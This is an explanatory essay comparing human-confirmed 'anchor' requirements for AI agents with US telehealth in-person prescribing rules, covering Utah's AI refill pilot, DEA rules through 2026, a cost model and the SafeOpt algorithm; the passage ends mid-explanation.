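# Requiring a human-confirmed decision before an AI agent acts, and what telehealth's in-person rules show about it

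## What a prior human-verified anchor is, and why telehealth is the comparison

A prior human-verified anchor is a decision or finding about a particular case that a qualified person confirmed before an AI system acts on it. Suppose a doctor in Utah examines a man with high blood pressure and prescribes lisinopril, a common drug for the condition. Some months later, the man asks an AI for a refill instead of going back to the doctor. The doctor's diagnosis and choice of drug and dose are the anchor, and the AI only has to decide whether they still hold for another 90 days. One proposed rule would let AI agents act alone only when a qualified person has already confirmed the decision they are building on.

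Utah residents can actually make this request. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived those requirements, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic, the company that runs the AI, first has an outside service check the man's identity. He photographs his old label or pill bottle, and the software matches the name on it to his. The software then searches Surescripts, a US network of prescription records, for any newer prescription. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it finds no problems, it sends the renewal to his pharmacy. If Surescripts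 shows a different dose, it hands the case to a Utah-licensed clinician, a step known as escalation. The software may never start a new drug or change the treatment.

### How an anchor differs from other human checks

Under per-action approval, a person confirms each action just before it happens. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI coding agents help scientists run large computations. The user must approve every computation before it is submitted, even if they have turned off confirmation for routine commands. An anchor, by contrast, concerns something earlier than the action, and the person who supplied it may not know what the AI later does, just as the doctor who prescribed the lisinopril never sees the renewal.

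A standing authorisation is a person's advance permission for a defined class of actions, without confirming each one. The PegasusAI agents have one for edits inside the user's own project folder. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) places case-by-case approval and standing authorisation at adjacent levels. At level A2, an agent takes a consequential action only after human approval, and at A3 it acts by itself within a "bounded authority envelope". Utah's agreement with Doctronic is a standing authorisation, since it covers a list of about 190 medicines and any resident who qualifies. The man with high blood pressure has seen his doctor, but no state official has looked at his case. His renewal therefore rests on two human decisions, the state's about a class of actions and the doctor's about his case, and only the doctor's is an anchor.

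Review after the fact can't stop the action under review, but it can expose a pattern before it spreads. Utah's design combines it with the other checks. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, which is per-action approval. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. A prior prescription is required throughout, even as the other human checks are reduced.

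An anchor is attractive because it requires no human attention at the moment of action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, bases its discussion of human oversight on the premise that nobody can approve every step in an agent's longer chains of action. It proposes approval checkpoints for risky steps, live monitoring, batch review, and AI-assisted oversight. It does not list an earlier human decision about the case as a separate category. The closest option it includes is reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out.

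Scales of AI autonomy also tend to leave out the anchor. PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, set out levels of autonomy for blood-pressure prescribing after a workshop in November 2025. At level 2, the AI recommends a change of medication and a clinician must approve it. At level 3, the AI tells patients to change their dose according to an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only when a reading crosses a safety threshold. At level 4, the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician watching. An anchored renewal is hard to place on this scale. Once the early reviews end, no clinician approves the individual renewal, which sounds like level 3 or 4, but the AI has less discretion than at level 2, where it can propose changes. The scale measures how closely people supervise an action, not how an anchor limits the actions available to the AI.

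### The five settings of an anchor rule

A rule requiring prior human confirmation can be applied only if it specifies who verifies, what they verify, how long the result lasts (the anchor lifetime), which later actions it covers (the anchor scope), and what happens to cases that have no anchor. Telehealth laws differ widely on these points.

Rules differ on whether the person who verifies must be the one who acts, a colleague in the same institution, or any licensed provider. Utah accepts a prescription from any licensed provider. US federal law is stricter about controlled substances, which are drugs under special legal control because people can misuse them. Those with a medical use are ranked from schedule II, the strictest, down to schedule V. The basic federal rule is that the prescriber must have examined the patient personally. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is less strict,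 and its practitioners may prescribe these drugs remotely if another VA practitioner has already seen the patient in person, according to Fierce Healthcare's *DEA issues 4th extension of telehealth controlled substance flexibilities*.

The rules differ just as much on what that person must verify. California's *Business and Professions Code* (2023) requires an "appropriate prior examination" before a doctor prescribes, but it lets a questionnaire count as one, with no live conversation, provided the doctor meets the standard of care. Most US states regard an online questionnaire alone as inadequate, according to CCHP's *Online Prescribing*, a state-by-state guide, though not all of them require an in-person meeting. "Examination" can therefore mean an online form under one rule and an hour in a clinic under another. Designers of software agents have begun to address this by recording what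 the human looked at. In *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that work with spatial data, the record of a human authorisation contains the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence viewed, and the exact revision of the task plan authorised.

Rules most often fail to specify an anchor's lifetime. The federal definition of a valid online prescription, which the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) quotes in *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), requires "at least 1 in-person medical evaluation" but sets no expiry date for it. The North Carolina Medical Board (1999) says established patients may not need a new history and examination for each new prescription, depending on reasonable medical practice. Doctronic's patients get a limited number of refills per drug before they must see a clinician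 again, in person or remotely. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), state officials proposed more exact limits for chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug. They would require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

An anchor's scope does not depend on its lifetime. Utah ties the anchor to one prescription, so the man's lisinopril decision supports only another 30, 60 or 90 days of lisinopril at the same dose. The federal definition ties it to the patient. Once a practitioner has examined someone, the evaluation can support later prescriptions for other drugs, as long as each has a legitimate medical purpose. An anchor that broad would let an AI agent take many different actions.

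How a rule treats cases without an anchor determines much of the burden it imposes. Doctronic's software turns away users whose identity or prescription it cannot establish. Under the federal rules, a patient who had not been examined in person had, in principle, to get an examination. *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) quotes Sid Khurana, a Las Vegas psychiatrist, as saying that this might mean a six-hour drive for a patient in rural Nevada, and that people already hesitant about mental health care give up when they meet another barrier. A rule can also allow exceptions, as federal rules do for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, which a clinician can prescribe remotely for six months to a new patient whom nobody has met in person.

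This last setting interacts with the others, because the more an anchor has to contain, the fewer people have one. An old pill bottle is easy to find. Utah officials considered requiring the patient's full health record, or a video appointment in its place, but decided only to encourage this, partly because, by an estimate they cite, 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

### Why telehealth is the comparison

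Telehealth is medical care given by video, telephone or written message when the clinician and patient are in different places. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending orders, editing files or spending money, rather than only giving answers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical software case in which a developer asks an agent to add a feature to a large program, and the agent writes the code, runs the tests and submits the change to the project for approval. Ordinary software around the AI model determines which tools the model can use and when it must stop and wait for a person.

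Telehealth and AI agents are very different, but both involve someone or something acting at a distance from the case. In telehealth, lawmakers have argued for years about what a qualified person must do first. For controlled substances, their main answer was an in-person rule, which requires the clinician and patient to have met physically before certain remote care is allowed. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 imposed this rule in the United States, regulators suspended it in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the DEA published its permanent replacement in December 2026.

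| Element | Telehealth under an in-person rule | AI agent under an anchor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A clinician who is somewhere else | An AI agent |
| The anchor | A physical examination of this patient | An existing prescription, or a plan that a person approved for this task |
| The later action | A remote prescription | A renewal, a change to a program, a payment |
| Lifetime and scope | Often no expiry; covers the patient | Open to the designer |
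| Cases with no anchor | Travel, an exception, or no treatment | Refusal or escalation |
| Harm the rule might prevent | Wrong treatment; diversion, where a drug passes to people or uses it was not meant for | Wrong or unwanted actions |
| Access the rule might cost | Treatment that patients delay or abandon | Work that waits for a person or never happens |

The suspension gave researchers a natural experiment, a change that happens for outside reasons and lets them compare outcomes with and without it. The in-person rule was dropped because of the pandemic, not because of how patients were doing under it, so a difference in outcomes afterwards may reflect the rule's effect. But the pandemic also closed clinics and kept frightened people at home, so if deaths among patients rose in 2020, the cause could be the suspension or these other disruptions. This problem is called confounding, which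 means that the compared groups differ in some way, other than the rule itself, that could explain the result. It also arises within a single year, since patients who choose video over a clinic may be younger, healthier or further from town than those who do not.

### What lifting the rule did not test

When US regulators lifted the in-person rule, a licensed human still made every prescribing decision. According to the National Law Review, the practitioner still had to be DEA-registered or exempt from registration, prescribe for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice, and use live two-way communication with the patient. The DEA's replacement framework also relies on a human clinician, who needs a special registration and must check state prescription databases before prescribing to a patient they have never met.

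The pandemic evidence compares clinicians who have met the patient in person with clinicians who have not. A human decides in both cases, so the comparison measures the value of the physical meeting, not the value of having a human decide. If patients did no worse without the visit, that is a reason to doubt that an anchor must include a physical examination. It is no reason to think that an AI can do the clinician's part, because the clinician on the screen may have made up for whatever the visit used to provide. A finding that patients did worse would apply more readily to AI, because an AI that cannot see the patient at all would presumably miss at least as much as a doctor on video.

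Some other differences make AI riskier than telehealth. A doctor who overlooks a bad combination of drugs endangers only that doctor's patients, but an AI system can repeat the same error across thousands. It is also less clear who is accountable for an AI's errors. In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah agreed not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against clinicians whose only role is to be the named prescriber on an AI renewal. Patients kept their right to sue, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later found that the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals from the cap. For agents in general, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes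 methods for attributing responsibility as still nascent.

In other respects the AI is easier to govern than a doctor. Doctronic must log every decision point for later review, which no clinic does for a physician's thinking. Testers can run the same software on a thousand cases before it is used with patients. Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which would remove the legal cover for every AI renewal in the state, whereas a medical board has to deal with careless doctors one by one.

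The comparison also needs a realistic account of human care. Participants in the PHTI workshop felt strongly that autonomous AI should be judged against the care people actually get. For blood pressure that care is poor, and about one in four US patients has it under control. Utah's officials made a similar point about renewals. A covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and most states let a pharmacist issue an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug when the prescriber can't be reached. The officials conceded, however, that a text exchange with an AI doesn't replace a pharmacist's face-to-face conversation or an emergency doctor's ability to examine the patient. The renewal service is also meant for long-term illness, where missing records matter most.

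### Three things an anchor might supply

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog essay on the Utah service, grants that a one-minute renewal is a real convenience for someone without a car or a nearby doctor, then asks what else the old, slower renewal did. At least three answers are possible, and they have different implications for the five settings.

An anchor may supply information about the case. The Medical Board of California's *Internet Prescribing* gives the classic medical reason for a prior examination: a drug can relieve a symptom while its cause, perhaps a serious disease, goes untreated. Some examination findings never reach a pharmacy's computer. Utah's memorandum describes the Surescripts data as a fill record and the full health record as a clinical narrative. For the man on lisinopril, the fill record shows that he collected his tablets, but the narrative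 might show that his blood pressure has since fallen too low, or that a specialist stopped the drug last month although the prescription is still nominally active. Such information goes out of date, so an anchor meant to supply it should have a short lifetime, and for some drugs a fresh laboratory result would be more useful than an old meeting.

Or the anchor may prove that the person is who they claim to be and needs what they ask for. Cohen Healthcare Law's *Prescribing through Telemedicine Raises Legal Challenges* quotes a warning from California's board that a questionnaire gives doctors no way to confirm that the patient is telling the truth. This proof matters a lot for stimulants and opioids, which people resell, but little for lisinopril. It is also the easiest of the anchor's functions to supply by other means. Doctronic uses an identity service and a photograph of the bottle. The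 DEA relies on prescription databases. Where a patient's state has none, the DEA's *Continuity of Care via Telemedicine for Veterans Affairs Patients* (2025) requires VA practitioners to check the department's own records before they prescribe more than a seven-day supply of a controlled drug.

The third possible function of the anchor is to provide someone who is accountable. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, holds that high-risk decisions need an identifiable person who authorised them and a "responsibility anchor". The system stores who confirmed an action, within what scope and under which version of the policy. An old prescription serves this function poorly, because the doctor who wrote it took responsibility for a course of treatment but did not agree to an AI's extension of it, and may have retired since. A rule could fully serve the other two functions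 and still leave an injured patient with nobody to hold to account.

Studies of what happened without in-person visits test some of these functions better than others. Diversion rates can be used to test whether the visit proved genuine need, and complication rates among patients who skipped an examination can be used to test whether it supplied information that a remote clinician could not get. The pandemic offers almost no evidence on answerability, because a licensed clinician was still responsible for every prescription written without a visit.

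## The in-person rule for prescribing controlled drugs remotely, from 2008 to December 2026

The federal in-person rule came out of the death of Ryan Haight, a high-school honours student who overdosed on prescription drugs in February 2001. His mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he was 17 when he ordered them on the internet and 18 when he died (Haight, 2007, *Testimony of Francine Haight*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush wants online drug sales curbed*, he paid with a debit card his parents had given him to buy baseball cards, and on the pharmacy's questionnaire he claimed to be a 25-year-old with chronic back pain. CBS News' *The Internet* reports that he claimed to be 21 and made up a car accident. The doctor who prescribed him hydrocodone, the opioid in Vicodin, never met him.

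Congress was also worried about volume. According to a statement by Senator Feingold (2008), a typical neighbourhood pharmacy filled about 180 prescriptions a day, 11 percent of them for controlled drugs, while a typical online pharmacy filled about 450, 95 percent of them for controlled drugs. That is roughly 20 controlled-drug prescriptions a day at the neighbourhood pharmacy and more than 400 at the online one.

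The Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act became law in October 2008 and took effect in April 2009, according to a white paper by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2023). It bars anyone from dispensing a controlled drug over the internet without a valid prescription. As adopted, the Act required the prescriber to have evaluated the patient in person at least once or to be covering for a colleague. "In person" means in the practitioner's physical presence. Prescribing without such a visit became an offence in itself, even if the drug was appropriate.

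The Act also contains seven exceptions, which it calls the "practice of telemedicine". One applies during a public health emergency. Another lets the DEA give prescribers a special registration, which was meant to improve access to remote prescribers in limited circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Special Registration for Telemedicine* (2018). A third lets the Attorney General and the health secretary jointly permit remote prescribing in other circumstances that they find consistent with public health and with controls on diversion. The DEA took 18 years to create the special registration, so prescribers could not use that exception until December 2026.

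### What one undated visit can verify

Of the five settings of an anchor rule, the Act is strict only about who verifies. It is loose about what they verify, since the definition fixes where the patient must be but leaves the content of the evaluation to the practitioner. It is even looser about lifetime and scope. One visit permits remote prescribing "indefinitely", according to the DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), even if the visit was for a different medical problem.

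Suppose a woman saw her family doctor in 2016 about a sprained wrist, and in 2026 she asks the same doctor by video for Xanax, a schedule IV sedative. The 2016 visit satisfies the Act's in-person requirement. The doctor still needs a legitimate medical purpose for the prescription, and state law may add requirements.

The 2016 visit established that the woman exists, that she is roughly the age she gives, and that the doctor would recognise her. Ryan Haight's questionnaire gave a false age, and a visit might well have saved him, because a boy of 17 can't easily pass for 25 in person. He might have passed for 21, though, and a doctor often has to take a patient's word about back pain. In the woman's case, the doctor could not have learned in 2016 about an anxiety disorder that began in 2024, or about sedatives that another doctor prescribed last month.

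The DEA's own case for physical examinations has the same problem. *Expansion of Buprenorphine Treatment via Telemedicine Encounter* (2025), which the DEA wrote with the Department of Health and Human Services, lists two benefits of an examination. It lets the practitioner assess the patient more fully and so choose a better treatment. It also helps the practitioner see whether the patient's medicines are working and whether the patient is taking them properly, which helps to control diversion. The first benefit fades as the visit gets older. The second mostly requires a visit after treatment has started, which the Act never requires. The visit that the Act does require is therefore poor evidence of present medical need, though it is good evidence of identity.

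### The suspension and the fight over replacing it

The health secretary declared a public health emergency over Covid-19 on January 31, 2020, which made the emergency exception available. The DEA used it in two letters to registered prescribers, dated March 25 and March 31. Prescribers could now prescribe drugs in schedules II to V by video to patients they had never examined in person, and buprenorphine for opioid addiction by telephone. The Act did not change, so its in-person rule would return when the exception ended.

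Many prescribers came to rely on the exception, though most prescriptions for controlled drugs still followed an in-person visit. The DEA cites unpublished data from Epic, Johns Hopkins and Stanford on 258 healthcare organisations. These organisations issued an estimated 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled drugs in 2024, and more than 7 million of them, about 16 percent, went to patients without a prior in-person evaluation.

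In March 2023 the DEA published two proposals to make part of the flexibility permanent, one for controlled drugs in general and one for buprenorphine. Under the buprenorphine proposal, a new patient could get a 30-day supply after a remote consultation and would then need an in-person examination. The patient could visit the prescriber, visit another DEA-registered practitioner who joined the prescriber on a video call, or get a written referral from a practitioner who had examined them. The last two options would have widened the first setting by letting another practitioner's examination count.

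The public had a month to respond and sent 38,369 comments, of which 2,915 concerned buprenorphine. The DEA sorted the buprenorphine comments by argument. The in-person requirement drew more of them than any other topic:

| Argument about the in-person requirement | Comments |
|---|---|
| It would cost patients too much money or time | 1,280 |
| General disapproval | 911 |
| Patients would lose care or get less of it | 359 |
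| Stigma: a visit could expose patients to their community | 230 |
| Physical or mental conditions make a visit hard | 217 |
| A visit adds nothing to a virtual evaluation for this treatment | 121 |
| The requirement is right | 11 |

Most of the specific objections were about getting to the in-person visit, and far fewer said the visit had no medical value. The referral option didn't help much, as commenters pointed out that many patients have no primary care doctor to refer them and that some practitioners would refuse to examine a stranger just to sign a form. The commenters chose to write in, so the counts indicate which problems they expected but can't be used to estimate what share of patients would have dropped out of treatment.

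Ateev Mehrotra, a Harvard physician who studies telehealth, told Fortune (2023) that it was unclear whether clinicians write fewer inappropriate prescriptions after in-person appointments than after remote ones. He saw no clear benefit in the proposals and substantial harm for some patients, many of them rural. But at a DEA listening session in September 2023, Dan Reck, who runs a company that treats opioid addiction, warned that telemedicine-only providers could become "buprenorphine mills" without regular visits and toxicology tests, as Backus reports. Another speaker described a "robust illicit market" for buprenorphine. Neither side had much outcome data to cite, though researchers have since published some on opioid treatment and stimulants.

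While it considered the comments, the DEA extended the flexibilities four times, first to November 2023 and then to the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Under the first extension, a clinician and patient who had begun their relationship remotely by November 11, 2023 could continue on the same terms for another year, so an earlier video call would have substituted for an earlier in-person visit. The second extension made this provision unnecessary by covering new patients as well.

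By the fourth extension, the agency was arguing against a sudden return of its own rule. It warned of a "telemedicine cliff," where patients would abruptly lose access, and cited Medicare, where telemedicine visits fell 24 percent in 17 days after a separate set of flexibilities lapsed in 2025. It estimated that another year without the in-person rule would save patients $18.4 million. That is less than three dollars for each of the 7 million prescriptions in the 2024 data, so the estimate presumably leaves out most of the harm to people who would have gone without treatment.

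### Buprenorphine gets a rule of its own

The DEA dealt with buprenorphine separately. The drug is a schedule III opioid, but it relieves cravings and withdrawal and lowers the risk of death from overdose. The agency cited a study in which only 28 percent of Americans likely to benefit from treatment for opioid addiction had received it. It concluded that the benefits of wider access outweighed a comparatively low risk of misuse and diversion.

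The resulting rule, published in January 2025, drops the compulsory in-person visit. A practitioner can start treatment by telephone and prescribe up to six months' supply, which can be split over several prescriptions. The practitioner must first check the patient's record in the state's prescription drug monitoring program, a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. If the database is unavailable, each prescription can cover only seven days, and the practitioner must keep trying to check the record. The pharmacist must check the patient's identity before handing over the drug.

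The DEA added the pharmacist's check because the patient might now never meet the prescriber in person. The pharmacist, whom the patient has to meet anyway, took over the identity check that the in-person visit had provided. The DEA gave up the physical examination, although it agreed with the 11 supporters that an examination can reveal things a remote consultation misses.

The six-month limit applies to the supply from one practitioner, and a break in treatment doesn't reset it. Someone who receives three months of buprenorphine, stops, and returns to the same practitioner a year later has three months left. After that, the practitioner must examine the patient in person or continue under another of the Act's telemedicine exceptions. The DEA refused to let telephone prescribing continue indefinitely because it saw a greater risk of misuse when the practitioner can't see the patient.

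The rule has been in force since December 31, 2025, after two postponements, but it has constrained few people so far. The DEA explained when it announced the fourth extension that practitioners could keep using the temporary flexibilities instead, which impose fewer requirements. The December 2026 rule keeps the six-month limit, which will matter more when the general flexibilities end in August 2027.

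### The final rule of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the DEA published its permanent rule, which finally creates the special registration, in two forms. A Telemedicine Prescribing Registration covers schedules III to V, including buprenorphine and sedatives such as Xanax. An Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration also covers schedule II, which includes strong opioid painkillers and stimulants such as Adderall (*New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth*, Psychiatric News, 2026).

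The advanced registration is open to seven specialties: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, pediatrics, neurology and oncology (Kuntz, 2026, *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*). Psychiatric nurse practitioners and physician assistants can qualify if they are certified in the specialty or have a practice agreement with a physician who has the registration.

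Prescribers also need a State Telemedicine Registration for each state where they treat patients this way, unless they are exempt. The DEA, rather than the state, issues the registration, which costs $55 per state for three years. Prescribers can work from a single registered location, but the laws of both their state and the patient's state still apply.

The database check is more demanding than the one for buprenorphine. For example, a psychiatrist in Nevada who treats a patient in Utah by video must check the databases of both states and of every state that has a data-sharing agreement with either. The psychiatrist must also check any other state where there is reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription, which may include Arizona if the patient spends winters there.

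The DEA received 6,475 comments on its January 2025 draft and removed several of the tighter controls. It had proposed that prescribers check databases nationwide after three years (American Hospital Association [AHA], 2025), but accepted that this was impracticable. It dropped a requirement that prescriber and patient be in the same state for schedule II drugs, and a 50 percent cap on the share of a registrant's schedule II prescriptions issued through telemedicine. A psychiatrist who met every patient only by video could not have stayed under that cap, so its removal makes fully virtual stimulant prescribing possible.

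A proposed registration for telemedicine companies was also dropped, so only individual clinicians are vetted under the new registrations, although a company may decide how many patients those clinicians see and how quickly. Federal prosecutors have brought cases against both telehealth companies and their clinicians.

The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, the date Kuntz's article gives for when prescribers will need the new registration, but the DEA has kept the temporary authority in force until the end of August 15, 2027. The agency doesn't expect to open applications until about June 15, which leaves about two months to apply. Clinicians who apply by August 15 may continue while the agency considers their applications. Anyone who misses the deadline will have to examine new patients in person, obtain the registration first, or find another exception.

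The record-keeping duties start even later. From January 1, 2028, prescriptions must carry a telemedicine registration number, clinicians must record the patient's identification in the chart, and pharmacies must report these prescriptions. Registered clinicians begin filing annual reports in 2032.

### Two routes to the same prescription

A prior visit is now one of two main routes to a remote prescription. A practitioner who prescribes only to patients they have already examined needs no special registration, because the law doesn't count this as the "practice of telemedicine". A practitioner who hasn't examined the patient can prescribe if they accept extra vetting and monitoring. The buprenorphine rule is a third, narrower route.

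| Setting | Prior visit (2008 Act) | Buprenorphine rule (2025) | Special registration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies | The prescriber, face to face | The prescriber remotely; the pharmacist checks identity | The DEA vets the prescriber, who then checks the patient |
| What they verify | Any in-person medical evaluation | Prescription record in the patient's state; identity | Prescription records in several states; identity |
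| Lifetime | No expiry | Six months' supply per practitioner | No new limit on days' supply; state registrations last three years |
| Scope | Any controlled drug the prescriber may prescribe | Buprenorphine for opioid addiction | Schedules III–V, or II–V for seven specialties |
| If the condition is not met | Another route or exception | A visit or another exception | A visit or another exception |

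The special registration is a standing authorisation, and the DEA never reviews the individual patient. In place of the visit, it requires a qualified prescriber, a current prescription record and documentation that investigators can check later. For some purposes this is better evidence than the visit. A database can show that a patient got the same sedative from two other doctors last month, which an examination in 2016 could not reveal. It can't show drugs bought on the street, as commenters told the DEA, and it contains little information about the patient's health.

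The woman with the sprained wrist can get Xanax from her old doctor without any of the new federal checks, while all of them apply to a patient who has talked to a psychiatrist by video every month for three years, although that psychiatrist surely knows the patient better. State law narrows the gap, since most states require some database checks of their own; for buprenorphine, the DEA counted 48 states and territories that do. The DEA couldn't close the gap by itself, because Congress set no time limit on how old the in-person visit can be, and the DEA's rule only fills in one of the statute's exceptions.

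### Reactions

The DEA's main argument for the new framework is that it ends reliance on repeated temporary extensions. In its announcement, the DEA (2026) also cites continuity of care for rural and elderly patients and people with limited mobility, and stronger safeguards against diversion. Assistant Administrator Cheri Oz called the result "an important balance" between access and preventing diversion.

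Medical and telehealth groups largely agreed. The American Medical Association (*DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*) was pleased that the agency had dropped the 50 percent cap and allowed photo identification not issued by a government. The AMA had warned that the cap could disrupt necessary care. The health plans' association ABHW (2026) welcomed a route without "unnecessary in-person requirements". ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, called the rule a landmark. All three had pressed for easier remote prescribing, so their approval is better evidence that the rule is workable for clinicians than that it will prevent misuse.

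*DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that telehealth lobbyists still expect some provisions to curb access. ATA Action objects that primary care doctors can't get the advanced registration. A family doctor who wants to prescribe Adderall to a new patient by video must therefore see them in person first, so patients far from any clinic still face the old barrier. The group also considers the database duty too open-ended, because a clinician can't easily know when the list of states is complete, and it fears that individual states will add their own restrictions.

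Its other complaint is that the DEA declined to tell pharmacists which features of a telemedicine prescription should count as warning signs. This could matter a good deal, because a patient can meet every federal condition and still be refused the drug at the pharmacy. A speaker at the 2023 listening sessions said that some pharmacies had refused buprenorphine prescriptions simply because they came through telemedicine.

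People who worry about prescription mills also have reason to complain. Reck had asked for regular visits and toxicology tests, but the registration route doesn't require any visits. ATA Action counts the absence of new blanket limits on patient volume among its successes. The DEA will have to detect mills from database checks, pharmacy reports and clinicians' records, and the pharmacy reports don't start until a year after the rule takes effect.

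## When the requirement is worth its cost: a simple model, and what learning theory proves

The DEA estimated what patients save without the in-person rule, but the harm that the visit prevents and the benefit that people lose when they can't get a visit also matter. A simple model can combine all three. It uses invented round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The gain or loss per request

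Suppose an AI agent handles prescription refill requests, and at first it serves everyone without any check. Each refill gives the patient a benefit, B, of 200. One refill in a hundred is a mistake (p = 1 percent) and causes harm, H, of 10,000. The expected harm per request is pH, or 100, so an unchecked refill has an average net benefit of 100.

A new rule then requires an anchor. Providing it costs c = 20 per request, and the person who checks the case catches a share d of the mistakes, which is the detection rate. Assume that this person corrects every mistake they catch, so that the patient still gets the benefit, and never refuses a sound request. For patients who can get an anchor, the rule prevents harm worth pdH and costs c. But a share q of patients, here 20 percent, can't get one. They lose B, though they also avoid the expected harm pH that came with the unchecked service. Averaged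 over everyone, the net gain per request is:

(1 − q)(pdH − c) − q(B − pH)

If the check catches half the mistakes, the first part is 0.8 × (50 − 20) = 24 and the second is 0.2 × (200 − 100) = 20, so the rule gains 4 per request. If the check catches only 30 percent, the first part falls to 8 while the second stays at 20, and the rule loses 12. The rule breaks even when the check catches 45 percent of mistakes.

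The loss from exclusion is 20 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how good the check is. A weak check therefore reduces access as much as a strong one but prevents less harm. Below a detection rate of 20 percent, the check wouldn't be worthwhile even if everybody could get one. Nobody can determine d from a rule's wording, so researchers have run experiments on people checking an AI's proposals.

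If the rule excludes too many people, even a good check can't make up for it. At d = 50 percent, the rule stops being worthwhile once q passes 23 percent, which is close to the estimated share of Utah adults without a primary care provider. At d = 100 percent, the threshold is 44 percent.

The result also depends on who the excluded people are and what happens to them:

| Change to the invented example | Net gain at d = 50% | Net gain at d = 30% |
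|---|---|---|
| No change | +4 | −12 |
| 10% of people have no anchor, instead of 20% | +17 | −1 |
| Excluded people would gain 400 from the service, not 200 | −36 | −52 |
| Excluded people face a 2% chance of harm, not 1% | +24 | +8 |
| Excluded people see a remote clinician, at a cost of 60 per request | +22 | +2 |

People with no other source of care probably gain more than average from an easy refill, so excluding them makes the rule much worse. If people without an anchor are instead the riskier cases, excluding them does little harm. The last row assumes the remote clinician catches the same share of mistakes as the ordinary check. This fallback turns the weak check's loss into a small gain even at three times the cost, because nobody goes without treatment.

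The result also depends on the assumption about sound requests. At d = 50 percent, a checker who wrongly refused about 2.5 percent of them would cancel the gain of 4.

The formula's result needs careful interpretation when H is large. If H is 30,000, an unchecked refill does more harm than good on average, so turning people away protects them. The rule then shows a gain of 76 per request even when d is 30 percent, but only because the unchecked service is so harmful. A patient with an anchor still loses 30 on average by using the service, so the best policy is to withdraw the service until the check improves.

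### How often to renew an anchor

One examination can support many later requests, which spreads its cost, but its information goes out of date. Let c = 100 now be the cost of one complete renewal instead of the cost per request. Renewing every T months costs c/T a month.

Suppose also that patients' circumstances change at a rate r of 2 percent a month, perhaps because they develop a new illness or start another drug. After a change, the old decision does harm worth h = 400 a month until the next renewal reveals the problem. A change can come at any point between two renewals, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, T/2. That makes the expected harm rhT/2 a month, and the total monthly cost is about:

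c/T + rhT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + rh/2, equals zero, which gives T = √(2c/(rh)). With these figures, T is √(200/8), or 5 months. Renewals and outdated decisions then cost 20 a month each. (The formula counts a second change in the same interval as extra harm, which overstates the harm by about 3 percent here.)

A regulator doesn't need to find the exact optimum. Renewing twice or half as often as the optimum raises the monthly cost from 40 to 50. Yearly renewal costs about 56, and monthly renewal 104. Because of the square root, underestimating h by a factor of four makes the chosen interval only twice as long as it should be.

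An anchor with no expiry date, like the Ryan Haight Act's, makes sense only if rh is close to zero, as it may be for identity. If r were a hundred times smaller, the best interval would be 50 months. A patient's medical need changes much faster, so a rule that sets the same interval for both will check identity too often or medical need too rarely.

The formula also assumes that each renewal reveals every change. If each renewal instead has an independent 50% chance of missing a change, the change lasts 1.5 intervals on average rather than 0.5. The best interval drops to about 2.9 months and the monthly cost rises to 69. Automatic alerts have the opposite effect. If a prescription database reveals three-quarters of changes immediately, renewals need to catch only the remaining quarter, and the best interval doubles to 10 months. Utah's search of prescription records is one reason physician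 visits there could be further apart, but it can't detect an untreated illness.

### SafeOpt: expanding from known safe cases

Neither calculation covers how close a later action must be to the decision that someone verified. Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem as "safe exploration". Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The algorithm looks for the best option while trying only options it can show to be safe. They tested it on data from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where a bad electrode setting is often painful.

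SafeOpt starts with a "seed" set of options already known to be safe. It assumes that similar options have similar results, specifically that the result changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two options (Lipschitz continuity). SafeOpt may try a new option only if the lowest plausible result at a known safe option, minus L times the distance to the new one, is still above the safety threshold.

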